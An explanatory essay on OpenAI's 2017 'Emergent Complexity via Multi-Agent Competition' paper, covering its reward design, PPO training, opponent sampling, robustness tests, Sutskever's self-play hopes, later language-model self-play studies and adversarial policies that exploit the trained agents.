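# OpenAI's "Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition" and complex behaviour from self-play

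## The experiment: four games, simple rewards and what the agents learned

*Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition* is a machine-learning paper by Trapit Bansal, Jakub Pachocki, Szymon Sidor, Ilya Sutskever and Igor Mordatch, who did the work at OpenAI. They posted it on the preprint server arXiv in October 2017 and presented it as a poster at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) in 2018. They set simulated bodies with legs against each other in simple contests, such as sumo wrestling and a penalty kick, and rewarded them mainly for winning. After hundreds of millions of timesteps of practice, the bodies could tackle, duck, block and, in the authors' interpretation, feint, although nobody had programmed these moves. "Emergent" in the title refers to such behaviour, which arises from the interaction of learning agents and isn't directly rewarded.

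The paper makes two claims based on these results. The first is that competition lets agents learn complex behaviour in a simple world. The complexity of a trained agent normally tracks the complexity of its environment, the paper argues, but even a flat arena becomes demanding when it contains a good opponent. The second is that competition provides a *natural curriculum*, in which the difficulty rises because opponents improve together. Agents face opponents of similar skill at each stage, without anyone having to design a series of lessons.

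### Rewards, policies and self-play

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. At each small time step, the agent receives an observation, takes an action and gets a numerical reward. The *policy* is the trained network that turns observations into actions. For each observation, it assigns probabilities to the possible actions, and the agent picks one at random according to those probabilities. The agent needs this randomness to try new actions.

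A long game often produces a single result at the end, and the learner has to work out how much of the credit or blame belongs to each move. Tesauro (1995), in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, calls this problem temporal credit assignment. It is severe for a wrestler that wins after 400 timesteps, having moved every joint at every step.

In *self-play* an agent trains against copies or earlier versions of itself, or against an opponent that learns alongside it. Bansal and his co-authors cite several precursors. In *Evolved Virtual Creatures* (1994) Karl Sims bred block-shaped creatures by simulated evolution and selected some of them for winning control of a green cube. Tesauro's backgammon program, TD-Gammon, began with random play and chose the moves for both sides. A later version finished one point behind a former world champion over 40 games. *Mastering the game of Go with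 deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) reported that AlphaGo, which learned from human experts' games and then from games against itself, beat the European champion 5–0. Two months before the competition paper, OpenAI announced in *Dota 2* (2017) a bot that had learned a one-against-one version of that video game from scratch by self-play and had beaten top professionals.

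Sims's creatures are the closest of these in subject, but their bodies evolved together with the circuits that controlled them, while Bansal and colleagues kept the bodies fixed and trained only the networks. The board games differ more, because a backgammon player picks from a list of legal moves and even a random player eventually finishes the game. A simulated humanoid has no such list and must learn to stand before it can have any strategy.

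### Two bodies, four games

Each agent controls one of two simulated bodies. The *ant* is a four-legged robot with 8 motorised joints, and the *humanoid* has arms, legs and 17 motorised joints. MuJoCo, a physics simulator common in robotics research, computes how the bodies move, collide and fall. Each agent observes the position, velocity and contact forces of its own joints, and the position of its opponent's joints. OpenAI's released code, *Competitive Multi-Agent Environments* (2017), contains six combinations of body and game. Ants and humanoids both play Run to Goal and Sumo, but only humanoids play You Shall Not Pass and Kick and Defend.

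What an agent earns for winning or losing, at the end of a match and only then, is the *competition reward*.

| Game | Task | Clear result | Special rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run to Goal | Two agents start face to face; each tries to reach the far side first | Winner +1000, loser −1000 | If neither arrives, −1000 each |
| You Shall Not Pass | A runner tries to reach the far side; a blocker tries to prevent it | Runner arrives: runner +1000, blocker −1000 | Runner fails: runner −1000; blocker +1000 if still standing at the end, 0 if not |
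| Sumo | Each agent tries to knock the other down or push it out of a round ring | Winner +1000, loser −1000 | Draw: −1000 each |
| Kick and Defend | A kicker tries to put a ball through a goal; a keeper defends | Winner +1000, loser −1000 | Keeper: +500 for touching the ball, +500 for still standing at the end |

Later researchers have often called these games zero-sum, meaning that one player's gain is exactly the other's loss. *Adversarial Policies* (2019), which attacked the trained agents OpenAI had released, uses the label throughout. The label fits a Sumo match that somebody wins, but not a draw, because both wrestlers then receive a reward of −1000.

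Because a draw is penalised as heavily as a defeat, a losing wrestler gains nothing by stalling. It also can't win by keeping its distance until a clumsy opponent falls. *Adversarial Policies* reports that the original Sumo rules count a match as a tie if a player falls before the other has touched it. A wrestler therefore has to make contact and stay up to earn anything.

The extra rules in the two asymmetric games mostly concern how an agent wins. A blocker that stops the runner by collapsing in its path gets nothing, but one that stops the runner and stays upright gets 1000. A keeper that saves the shot, touches the ball and stays on its feet can get 2000, twice what a scoring kicker gets. Bansal and colleagues kept the keeper's two bonuses because they led to more realistic-looking defending. The paper is interesting for how little the designers had to specify. These bonuses are a small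 exception, so the keeper's upright stance and its reaching for the ball did not come purely from competition.

### Getting started: the exploration reward

An untrained humanoid falls over within a few steps whatever its opponent does, so an agent that learned only from match results would get almost no information about which actions were good. Bansal and colleagues therefore added an *exploration reward*, which the agent receives at every step early in training for basics such as standing or moving forward. They called it crucial for learning, but agents that kept receiving it until the end of training lost to agents that no longer received it.

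They built it from rewards that earlier researchers had used to teach simulated bodies to walk. The humanoid's walking reward at each step is

$$v_{fwd} - 0.1\lVert a\rVert^2 - 5\cdot10^{-7}\lVert F_{impact}\rVert^2 + C_{alive}$$

Here $v_{fwd}$ is forward speed and $a$ is the agent's action, so the second term penalises large actions. $F_{impact}$ is the contact force, which also carries a small penalty. $C_{alive}$ is +5 when the centre of the body is at least 1.0 units above the ground, and −5 otherwise.

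Each game then has its own version. The Sumo reward leaves out the speed term and subtracts the wrestler's distance from the centre of the ring, so at first the agents learn to stand in the middle. In Run to Goal, each runner gets the walking reward minus its remaining distance to the goal. The blocker in You Shall Not Pass earns more the further the runner still has to go. In Kick and Defend, the reward for the kicker falls as the kicker gets further from the ball and as the ball gets further from the goal. The keeper's reward rises as the ball gets further from the goal, and the keeper gets its standing bonus only when it stands in front of the goal area. These simple terms already encourage some strategy, since the keeper has had many thousands of small rewards for the ball being away from the goal by the time the result of a match counts for much.

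The authors then withdrew the help by *annealing*, that is, by reducing the weight of the exploration reward gradually to zero. The full reward at step $t$ of a match is

$$r_t = \alpha_t s_t + (1-\alpha_t)\,\mathbb{1}[t=T]\,R$$

where $s_t$ is the exploration reward at that step, $R$ is the competition reward, and the symbol $\mathbb{1}[t=T]$ equals 1 at the last step of the match and 0 at every other. The weight $\alpha_t$ starts at 1 and falls to 0. (Despite the subscript, it changes from one round of training to the next, and not in the course of a match.) In most of the games it takes 500 rounds, or *iterations*, to get there, and in Kick and Defend 1000.

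At iteration 250 in Sumo, the exploration reward has a weight of 0.5, so the wrestler collects half of the usual exploration reward at each step and a win adds 500 at the last step. From iteration 500 onwards, only the result counts, and the wrestler receives +1000 or −1000 at the last step and zero at every step before. A kicker at iteration 250 is only a quarter of the way through this shift, so its exploration reward has a weight of 0.75 and a goal adds 250.

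Those figures overstate a win's value to an agent at the start of a match, because training also discounts future rewards. The agent maximises a sum in which a reward $t$ steps away is multiplied by $0.995^t$. Since $0.995^{500}$ is about 0.082, a win 500 steps away is worth about 82 at the start, even with the exploration reward gone.

The exploration reward gives a humanoid standing two units from the centre of the ring roughly 3 per step (5 for being upright, minus 2 for the distance, ignoring the small costs of effort and impact). Discounted in the same way over 500 steps, this comes to about 550. Halfway through the annealing, when both rewards are weighted by half, standing near the middle is worth about 275 at the start of a match, compared with 41 for eventually winning. With 50 steps left, the win is worth about 390 and the remaining exploration reward less than 70. So for a good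 part of the annealing period, the result of the match mostly shapes what agents do late in a match, while the reward for staying upright dominates before then. In Sumo the two rewards seldom conflict, since a wrestler that falls after contact has lost.

### The training loop

The agents learned through proximal policy optimization (PPO), an algorithm that OpenAI researchers had published three months earlier in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017). PPO alternates between running the current policy to record what happens and adjusting the network so that actions that turned out better than expected become more likely and actions that turned out worse become less likely. The *advantage* measures how much better or worse an action turned out by comparing the reward that followed it with a forecast from a separate learned estimate, the value function.

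The danger is overshooting. A batch of experience shows how good the actions were under the policy that produced it, and if the network changes too much on the strength of one batch, that evidence no longer applies. PPO deals with this by maximising

$$L^{CLIP}(\theta)=\hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\Big[\min\big(\rho_t(\theta)\,\hat{A}_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t(\theta),\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\big)\Big]$$

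Here $\theta$ is the weights of the network, $\hat{A}_t$ is the estimated advantage of the action at step $t$, and $\hat{\mathbb{E}}_t$ is an average over the batch. The ratio $\rho_t$ is the probability of the action under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. Schulman and his co-authors write this ratio as $r_t$, which would clash with the reward here. The clip function keeps the ratio between $1-\epsilon$ and $1+\epsilon$, with $\epsilon$ typically 0.2.

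Suppose an action had probability 0.10 and an advantage of +10. If the network raises the probability to 0.12, the ratio is 1.2 and the term is worth 12. If it raises the probability to 0.20, the ratio is 2, but the clipped value is still 12. The formula takes the smaller of the clipped and unclipped values, so raising the probability above 0.12 doesn't increase the term. If the advantage were −10 and the network still doubled the probability, the unclipped value would be −20 and the clipped value −12, so the term would be −20. The formula therefore limits the gain from a change in the right direction but not the penalty for a change in the wrong direction.

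Schulman and colleagues tested the effect of clipping on seven simulated robot tasks, using a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1. The average score was 0.82 with $\epsilon = 0.2$. With no limit on how much the policy could change, the average was −0.39, worse than random, mainly because of a very low score on one task.

In the competition experiments one iteration went as follows:

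1. The current policy played matches until it had produced 409,600 samples, a sample being one timestep of experience. That is the equivalent of about 820 matches of 500 steps.
2. The opponent in those matches was an earlier version, which the program drew at random from the training history, and usually not the newest one.
3. PPO went over the batch several times and adjusted the network: six passes for simple feed-forward networks, three for networks with a memory that carries information from one step to the next (LSTMs). The released Sumo and Kick and Defend agents are LSTMs.
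4. The new policy joined the history, the exploration weight dropped a little, and the next iteration began.

In Sumo and Run to Goal both sides have the same task, so a single policy can learn by playing its own past versions. In the other two games, a kicker faces a keeper and a runner faces a blocker. These roles have different tasks, so the authors trained a separate policy for each role, with both sides learning at the same time. They also varied the starting conditions, such as the ball's position, so that agents would not simply memorise one set-up. When the positions of both the ball and the agents varied widely from the beginning, the agents never learned to kick, so the authors started with little variation and added more as training went on.

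*Adversarial Policies* reports that the released agents were each trained for between 680 and 1360 million timesteps. If that study counts timesteps the way Bansal and colleagues count samples, this is roughly 1700 to 3300 iterations. An exploration reward that disappears after 500 iterations would then have been present for the first 15 to 30 per cent of training. After that, the agents learned only from wins, losses and the special rules in the table.

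### What the agents did

The evidence for the learned behaviours is a set of videos and the authors' descriptions. Bansal and colleagues don't report how often any of the moves occurred, and they say that different random seeds (the numbers that fix a network's starting weights and the chance events of training) often led to somewhat different behaviour. Each description therefore shows that competition under these rewards can produce a behaviour, but not whether it usually does.

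In Run to Goal, the ants blocked each other, braced themselves and used their legs to topple the opponent on the way to the goal. The humanoids instead tried to avoid each other and ran very fast. When they occasionally collided, they tried to recover from the impact.

The clearest example of a move and counter-move came from You Shall Not Pass, where the blocker learned to raise a hand to bar the way and the runner "eventually learned to duck" to get across. The runner's reward had no term for ducking or avoiding the blocker's arm. Ducking would not help on an open track or against a blocker that kept its arms down, so it depended on what the blocker had learned.

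The Sumo humanoids developed a stable fighting stance and learned to knock the opponent with their heads. In another run, one wrestler began charging, and its opponent stepped out of the way at the edge of the ring. The authors describe the sidestep as an attempt to fool the charging agent. Like ducking, it helps only against a particular kind of opponent, because stepping aside when nobody is charging just moves the wrestler closer to the edge.

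The kicker in Kick and Defend learned to go to the ball wherever it was, kick it high with its feet and try to avoid the defender. The keeper moved in response to the kicker's motion and used its hands and legs to block the ball. OpenAI's announcement, *Competitive Self Play*, also lists catching and diving for the ball among the learned behaviours. The kicker's most discussed habit is a quick movement left and right once it is close to the ball, which the authors again describe as fooling the defender. They report no measurement of its effect on the keeper, such as whether keepers went the wrong way more often after it, so that description rests on how the motion looks.

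## Does competition explain the complexity, and does it lead to general ability?

The paper's first claim is that a competitive environment with self-play can produce behaviour "far more complex than the environment itself". Bansal and colleagues count the other agents as part of the environment, so the environment gets harder as those agents improve, even though the arena and rules stay the same.

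This reasoning uses "environment" in two senses. If the environment includes the opponent, an agent's behaviour isn't more complex than it, because the opponent is about as complex as the agent. The claim that behaviour can be more complex than the environment holds only if "environment" means what the designers specified. It is then a practical claim that designers can get complex behaviour without building a complex world.

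The paper doesn't define complexity, so its claim that self-play can produce behaviour "far more" complex than the environment can't be checked as a quantity. One standard measure in computer science, Kolmogorov complexity, is the length of the shortest program that produces a thing. By that measure, a trained wrestler can't be much more complex than the game and the learning algorithm together, since running the two from the same random seed would produce the same wrestler. Self-play adds a great deal of computation. "Complex" in the paper must therefore mean something looser, such as varied, skilful and hard to program by hand.

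"Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition" uses Go as an example of a game with simple rules and deep strategy. Go suits the claim well because the environment is only a board and some stones, yet a player needs far more strategy against an expert than against random moves.

Sumo is a less clear case. Its rules are as short as those of Go, but the game also relies on a physics engine that computes every collision and a humanoid body with 23 degrees of freedom (independent ways of moving). Much of what looks complex in the videos depends on both. Head-butting, for example, depends on the body the designers chose. A humanoid can also learn to walk or run without an opponent. Bansal and colleagues acknowledge this by citing a 2017 study by Nicolas Heess and others, who produced complex movement in single agents by building the complexity into the environment and the rewards. So running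 and balancing are weak evidence for the claim. The runner's ducking is much better evidence, because only the blocker's learning made it useful.

### The exploration-reward test

The agents also received an exploration reward early in training, which may have taught them the interesting behaviour. To test this, Bansal and colleagues trained a second group of agents on the sum of the exploration and competition rewards throughout. They then played these agents against agents trained with annealing, in which the exploration reward is gradually phased out. The two groups met in Sumo and in Kick and Defend at various points during training, and each measurement was an average over 800 games. In Kick and Defend, the annealed agents were tested both as kicker and as keeper.

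The annealed agents beat the non-annealed ones by a margin and needed fewer samples to learn. Without annealing, the Sumo agents just stood and moved towards the centre of the ring, and the keepers learned to stay upright but not to defend. The kickers carried the ball towards the goal with their bodies instead of kicking it, and an annealed keeper easily stopped them.

The reward formulas explain these habits quite well. Apart from the terms for walking, the kicker's exploration reward is

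$$-\lVert x-b\rVert-|b_x-g|$$

where $x$ is the kicker's position, $b$ the ball's position, $b_x$ the ball's position along the length of the pitch, and $g$ the position of the goal line. Suppose the ball lies straight ahead, between the kicker and the goal. The two distances then add up to the kicker's own distance from the goal line. If it kicks the ball five units forward, the first term gets worse by five and the second improves by five, so the kick earns nothing. Walking forward with the ball earns more at every step, and the ball can't roll away to the side.

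In the Sumo example, the wrestler earns an exploration reward of about 3 per step for standing near the middle. It can stand there until the match ends in a draw at step 500, or it can fight, which settles the match at step 100. After discounting, standing is worth about 470 at the start of the match, including the penalty for the draw. Fighting is worth about 842 if the wrestler wins and −369 if it loses. Fighting is therefore the better choice only if the wrestler has more than a 69 per cent chance of winning, and against an equally skilled opponent it has only 50 per cent. Without the exploration reward, the threshold drops to 43 per cent, so the wrestler does better to fight an equal opponent. Real matches are messier, but the example shows how a reward meant to help beginners can make experienced wrestlers passive.

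Bansal and colleagues conclude that the learned behaviours come mostly from the natural curriculum of competition and not from the exploration reward. Agents that kept the exploration reward behaved in simpler ways, which supports the claim about that reward. But the experiment doesn't show that competition produced the complexity, because both groups trained against opponents that were also learning. Isolating the effect of competition would take a group with the same win-or-lose reward and an opponent that never improves, or a group that faces rising difficulty from some other source. The paper has neither. It also scores the agents by how often they win, which gives an obvious advantage to agents trained only to win.

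### The wind test

If competition teaches general skills, they should be useful outside the game. Bansal and colleagues tested a humanoid trained in Sumo by removing its opponent and adding gusts of simulated wind, which were not part of its training. They compared it with a humanoid that had the same network design but had learned to walk without an opponent.

Each episode lasted at most 500 steps. After 50 calm steps, a gust arrived every 50 steps. Each gust blew at full force for one step, then weakened by a tenth at each step. The wind pushed the Sumo agent towards the centre of the ring in half the episodes and away from it in the other half. It pushed the walker from the front or behind. An episode ended early if the agent fell over or the wind pushed it out of the arena.

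| Force of gust | Sumo agent: steps before falling | Walking agent: steps before falling |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 372 ± 146 | 179 ± 54 |
| 300 | 327 ± 150 | 139 ± 42 |
| 400 | 247 ± 143 | 116 ± 32 |
| 500 | 181 ± 114 | 103 ± 23 |
| 600 | 123 ± 57 | 95 ± 20 |

The figures are averages over 200 episodes, with standard deviations. The Sumo agent lasted longer at every force, and its score in light wind would probably have been higher without the 500-step limit. Its advantage shrank as the wind got stronger. Excluding the 50 calm steps, it lasted about 2.5 times as long as the walker at force 200 and 1.6 times as long at force 600. The paper describes one agent of each kind, so the standard deviations show how much results varied between episodes, but not how much they would vary between training runs.

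OpenAI's claim in its blog post that walking agents "would fall over immediately" overstates the data. At the lowest force, the walker fell on average at step 179, after three gusts. Even at the highest force, it stayed up for about 45 steps after the wind began.

The larger problem is that the test compared the Sumo agent with an agent trained to walk forward. The Sumo agent had trained to hold its ground while being pushed, and its early exploration reward encouraged it to stand near the centre. The walker had never been pushed. One would therefore expect the Sumo agent to do better in wind even if competition had no special value as a training method. A fairer comparison would be with a humanoid trained alone to stand still under random shoves. The test does show that the Sumo agent can keep its balance without an opponent in front of it, which is a real if modest form of transfer, but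 it can't show that competition produces better balance than a simpler training method would.

### "Something out of nothing"

Ilya Sutskever, who co-wrote the paper and co-founded OpenAI, hoped self-play would lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can do any intellectual task a person can. An email he sent to Elon Musk and Greg Brockman on 12 June 2017 has a section headed "Self play as a key path to AGI". OpenAI (2024) published it with other early company emails in December 2024, during a legal dispute with Musk.

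The argument is that agents at any level of ability get exactly the right level of challenge from others like them, and can meet it only by outsmarting those opponents. The "solution" to self-play is therefore to become more and more intelligent, "without bound". Since a game with simple rules can require an immensely complex strategy, self-play gives "something out of nothing". The same section, which appeared four months before the competition paper, mentions training agents to be dexterous through fighting and links to a video of wrestling ant-shaped robots.

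A month later, in an email of 12 July, Sutskever gave a rough timeline for the idea. He wrote that in as little as four years, an overnight experiment might use enough computing power for "an actual chance of waking up to AGI", given the right algorithm. Finding that algorithm would take two to four more years of experiments "in a competitive multiagent simulation", which puts the date at about 2023 to 2025.

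The weak step in the June argument is from outsmarting opponents to becoming more intelligent in general. A wrestler that trains against improving opponents gets better at wrestling, but Sumo doesn't reward it for learning unrelated skills such as arithmetic. An endless supply of well-matched opponents could produce endless progress in a narrow skill. The argument supports general intelligence only if the game requires every important ability, or if skills learned in a narrow game carry over to other tasks.

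Sutskever later came to a similar view. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that self-play, as researchers had done it in the past, was "too narrow", though good for negotiation, conflict, some social skills and strategy. It had been appealing, he said, because it could create models with computing power and no data, which matters if data is the bottleneck. But he thought the idea "did find a home" in related set-ups, such as debate between models or a model whose job is to find mistakes in another's work.

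### Do the skills transfer? Evidence from language models

Language models provide a more direct test of transfer, because researchers can train one on a game and then give it a mathematics exam. But unlike the wrestlers, which began as random networks, a language model has already learned from an enormous amount of human writing, so any gain from self-play builds on that earlier learning.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SPIRAL*, trained models on three text games: noughts and crosses, Kuhn poker (a simplified form of poker) and a negotiation game. One model played both sides and was rewarded only for the final result. The researchers tested it on eight benchmarks of mathematics and general reasoning, none of which it had trained on. The average score of Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model not trained to follow instructions, rose from 34.0 to 44.5 per cent. Surprisingly for such a small game,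 training on Kuhn poker alone raised the score to 43.4 per cent.

That is transfer well beyond negotiation and strategy, and it seems to count against Sutskever's 2025 view. But the gain varied a lot between models. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had already been trained to follow instructions, only went from 23.9 to 25.9. The games may plausibly be drawing out, for the most part, reasoning habits that a base model has picked up from text but doesn't use reliably. Liu and colleagues tracked such habits, and their results offer some support for this. By late training, working through a problem case by case appeared in 72 per cent of the games and 71 per cent of the mathematics solutions. Calculating expected values, which is more specific to gambling, appeared in 78 per cent of the games but only 28 per cent of the solutions.

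*SPIRAL* also compares learning opponents with fixed ones, which the 2017 paper does not do. A model trained against a fixed opponent, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, went from winning none of its games to winning 62.5 per cent, but its reasoning improved less than the self-play model's. Liu and colleagues infer that the model had learned to exploit one opponent. This is evidence that an improving opponent helps, at least in these games.

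It is harder to say how much self-play adds to what a model could learn by imitation. In *SPIRAL*, training the same base model to imitate 25,000 games played by a stronger model raised its score to 39.7, a gain about half as large as the one from self-play. *GameSmith* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separated the two stages on a larger scale, using 26 new games written by a language model and the three from *SPIRAL*. Training Qwen3-4B-Base to imitate a larger model playing against itself raised its average on 13 benchmarks from 45.5 to 62.5, and self-play then raised it to 64.9. Across four models, the self-play stage added between 0.3 and 2.8 points.

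Li and colleagues also trained the same model on ordinary reasoning problems, with the same teacher and the same amount of text. It scored 60.8, not far below the 62.5 from games. Another model, Mistral-Nemo, scored 5.8 points higher with the ordinary problems than with the games. Games are therefore a useful source of practice, partly because they need no human-written answers, but they don't seem uniquely effective for teaching reasoning. The main model's extra gain from self-play was mostly in logical deduction, the benchmark tasks most like the games. This fits Sutskever's complaint about narrowness better than the headline results do.

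Another study suggests that transfer is fragile when winning is the only reward. Feng, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Stratagem*, argue that such a reward strengthens any reasoning that wins, including rules of thumb like "King beats Queen" that are useless elsewhere. When they reran *SPIRAL* with its official code, the model's score on AMC-23, a set of 40 competition mathematics problems, fell from 50 to 45 per cent after training, whereas Liu and colleagues had reported a rise from 42.4 to 61.6. The drop is only two questions, and the rerun gained about 18 points on another mathematics benchmark. With an added reward for abstract reasoning, which GPT-4 graded, the AMC-23 score reached 60 per cent.

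None of these experiments removes competition while keeping everything else the same. Kim (2026) tried to do that in *Does the Competitive Component of Adversarial Self-Play Improve Legal Reasoning?* Kim trained one model to write legal arguments that had to survive an adversary's attack, with a program checking the citations on both sides. A control model was trained in a similar way, but without the adversary or the reward for surviving. In a blind comparison, a judge model preferred the competitive model 28 times and the control 29 times, with 9 ties. After Kim strengthened the adversary, the result was 32 to 32, with 2 ties.

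Kim rightly calls the study underpowered, because with 57 decided comparisons the first result is consistent with a true win rate anywhere from about 36 to 62 per cent. The competitive model had an early 29 per cent advantage on 18 cases, but this disappeared when Kim extended the set to 29 cases. Even so, testing the claim about competition requires this kind of control, and Kim found no benefit from competition.

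Later results also cast doubt on Sutskever's phrase "without bound". In a newer form of self-play, a model sets problems for itself instead of playing a game. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), for example, one model both proposes and solves programming tasks, and running the code checks the answers. Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, found that methods like this stop improving in long runs. The problem-setter earns reward for problems that are hard but solvable, but it drifts towards needlessly complicated ones from which the solver learns nothing.

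To address this, they gave the model a third role, a guide that scores each problem for clarity and for relevance to a fixed set of unsolved theorems. With the guide, a prover with 7 billion parameters solved more of those theorems after 200 rounds than a 671-billion-parameter model did with four attempts at each. In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) likewise found that a strict filter on self-made tasks kept training stable under every reward they tried, and that none did without it. In both studies, self-play kept working only when something outside the contest between the two roles controlled what the model practised on.

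## Is an equal opponent always the right teacher?

The paper's second claim is that competition provides a natural curriculum. The argument has four steps:

1. In a competitive game, the opponent sets the difficulty.
2. Self-play gives every agent an opponent of about its own skill, whether the agent is a beginner or an expert.
3. Agents learn fastest when the difficulty matches their skill.
4. Learning therefore continues without a designer adding new tasks.

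Bansal and colleagues call this curriculum "perfect" and say that it allows "maximally rapid learning". Their own experiments don't support anything that strong.

The opponent sets only part of the difficulty. Two untrained humanoids are evenly matched but learn almost nothing from each other, so the researchers had to design part of the training themselves, using an exploration reward and gradually widening the range of starting positions. Some later methods also make the environment part of the curriculum. MAESTRO, described in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025), chooses the opponent and the environment together, because a good match in one environment may be a poor one in another.

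### Choosing an opponent from the past

Two agents that start out equal can become unequal even if each always trains against the newest version of the other. When Bansal and colleagues trained ants this way in Run to Goal, one pulled ahead early and the other never caught up. The losing ant may have been unable to recover because an ant that loses every match gets −1000 whatever it tries, so it can no longer learn from the results which actions were better.

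Training was more stable when agents faced random old versions of their opponents. To find out how far back this *opponent sampling* should go, the authors drew the opponent's version number from

$$\mathrm{Uniform}(\delta v,\ v)$$

where $v$ is the number of the newest version and $\delta$ lies between 0 and 1. If the newest version is number 4000, then $\delta = 1$ always picks that one, $\delta = 0.5$ picks any version from 2000 to 4000, and $\delta = 0$ picks from the whole history. They trained Sumo agents with four values of $\delta$ and played them against each other at 30 points in training, with 800 games per pairing each time. The games missing from these averages were draws.

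| Opponents come from | $\delta$ | Humanoid wins | Humanoid losses | Ant wins | Ant losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newest version only | 1.0 | 0.25 | 0.53 | 0.34 | 0.41 |
| Newest fifth of the history | 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.42 |
| Newest half | 0.5 | 0.63 | 0.17 | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| Whole history | 0.0 | 0.35 | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.32 |

The paper concludes that training against the newest opponent is worst. Among humanoids, the agent trained this way won least often, but the agent that sampled the whole history lost about as often (0.54 against 0.53). For ants, the three rules that leave out the older half of the history gave almost the same results. The paper describes one agent per rule, and different random seeds often gave different behaviour, so the small gaps could easily be luck.

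The large age gaps between agents and their opponents count against the idea that the most evenly matched opponent teaches fastest. The best humanoid trained against opponents as little as half its age, and the best ant also met opponents that had barely begun to learn. Bansal and colleagues suggest that an ant moving at random is still a decent opponent in a small ring, whereas a random humanoid falls over within a few steps. On this view, an earlier version of an opponent is useful as long as it can put up some fight.

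Rock-paper-scissors shows how training against old opponents can help. Suppose one player favours rock. An opponent training only against this player will learn to play paper, the first player will then learn scissors, and the opponent will go back to rock. Each change helps against the current opponent, but neither player gets better overall. Zhong, Zhou and Peng (2020), in *Efficient Competitive Self-Play Policy Optimization*, observed that when learners trained only against the latest version, their strategies circled the *Nash equilibrium*, where neither player can gain by changing strategy alone (here, playing each move a third of the time). Old opponents reduce the circling, because a player that switches entirely to paper now loses to the scissors players still in the pool of opponents.

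In a simple football game on a 6-by-9 grid, Zhong and colleagues found that agents facing random past opponents learned more slowly than agents under any other rule, because they wasted practice on weak opponents. Their own method trains several agents at once and pairs each with the opponent it currently does worst against. With the same amount of practice per agent, this method produced stronger players in both grid football and ant wrestling. Agents may therefore learn more from a somewhat harder opponent than from an equal one.

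Playing the newest version can still work well when training is short. In *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2* (2026), a study of the card game Big 2, a PPO agent that trained against its current self scored 1.4 to 3.2 percentage points higher than one that trained against saved versions. It also did better than an agent that trained only against Smart, a fixed, rule-based player, even when Smart was the test opponent. This comparison of improving opponents with a fixed one is some of the best evidence for a natural curriculum. The study adds that a varied pool might do better over longer training.

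When Bansal and colleagues trained their agents for a long time, the agents began to overfit. They became good against their usual opponent but not against others, such as one trained from a different random seed. Win rates also swung as each side adapted to the other. To counter this, the researchers trained three policies together and picked each match's opponent at random from all three, including their past versions. They then compared the best of these with the best of three policies trained separately. The group-trained humanoid did significantly better, but the ants were about equal. The researchers suspect that ants from different runs behave too similarly for the extra variety to help.

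### A blocker that never stands up

A pool like this prepares an agent for opponents that learned similarly. It doesn't show how the agent would do against an opponent trained only to find its weaknesses. *DiffFP* (2025), a paper on a related training method, notes that Bansal and colleagues didn't study *exploitability*, which is how badly a policy does against the opponent best suited to beating it.

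Adam Gleave and five colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, ran that test on OpenAI's released agents in *Adversarial Policies*. They stopped each victim from learning further, then trained a new agent to beat it. The attacker could play against the victim but had no access to its network. It trained for 20 million timesteps, less than 3 per cent as many as the victims. An agent trained this way has an *adversarial policy*, meaning one trained to beat a fixed opponent by exploiting its weaknesses.

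In You Shall Not Pass, the adversarial blocker never stands up. It drops to the ground in a contorted position, and the runner falls over without being touched. This blocker won 86 per cent of its matches, while OpenAI's normal blocker won 47 per cent.

To find out why this worked, Gleave and colleagues hid the blocker's actual position from the runner, replacing it in the runner's observations with a fixed position typical of the start of a match.

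| Blocker | Wins against the normal runner | Wins against the blinded runner |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 47% | 78% |
| Adversarial | 86% | 1% |

Blinding the runner made it worse against the normal blocker but almost unbeatable against the adversarial one. The adversary therefore wins by influencing what the runner observes rather than by getting in its way. Unfamiliar behaviour alone isn't enough, because blockers that lay limp or moved at random won less than 1 per cent of the time.

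This is a problem for the curriculum argument, because "an opponent of equal skill" assumes that skill is a single scale. In a *transitive game*, players can be ranked so that the higher-ranked always tends to beat the lower-ranked. Wrestling and football look transitive, since professionals reliably beat amateurs. The four humanoids in the sampling experiment could also be ranked, with each agent winning more often than it lost against every agent below it. But no single ranking fits the table above, because the normal runner is the better of the two runners against one blocker and far worse against the other. A runner can therefore compete evenly with the opponents it meets in self-play and still lose to one that can't stand.

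The other games gave weaker results. In humanoid Sumo a wrestler loses if it falls, so the adversary learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. In 88 per cent of matches, one victim fell over trying to tackle it. Against two other victims the adversary won only 62 and 45 per cent of matches, less than OpenAI's normal wrestlers did. Gleave and colleagues had changed OpenAI's tie rule so that a wrestler lost if it fell before any contact. This may have raised the adversary's score, although a tie would have been just as bad for the victim.

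The attack worked much less well on ants. Gleave and colleagues think this is because an attacker with an ant's body can manipulate fewer numbers in the victim's observations (15, compared with 24 for a humanoid). That is plausible, but they compared only two bodies, and a four-legged ant is also harder to topple.

Retraining the runner against the adversarial blocker cut that blocker's win rate from 87 per cent to about 10. But a runner that practised only against the adversary forgot how to play the normal blocker. One that practised against both did better, though the normal blocker now beat it 57 per cent of the time, up from 48. Gleave and colleagues then trained new adversaries against the retrained runners, and these won at least as often as the first had. The blocker's posture no longer disrupted the runners, but the new adversaries won by lying on the ground and tripping them.

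### The Dota bot and "playing weirdly"

OpenAI had met the same problem a few months before the competition paper. In his email of 12 July 2017, which OpenAI published, Sutskever also wrote that the company's Dota 2 bot had beaten its top test player. It could still be exploited "by playing weirdly", he wrote, although each extra day of training made this harder. Eight days later, in an email reproduced in *OpenAI Email Archives*, he wrote that the bot was "no longer exploitable" and that unconventional strategies no longer beat it.

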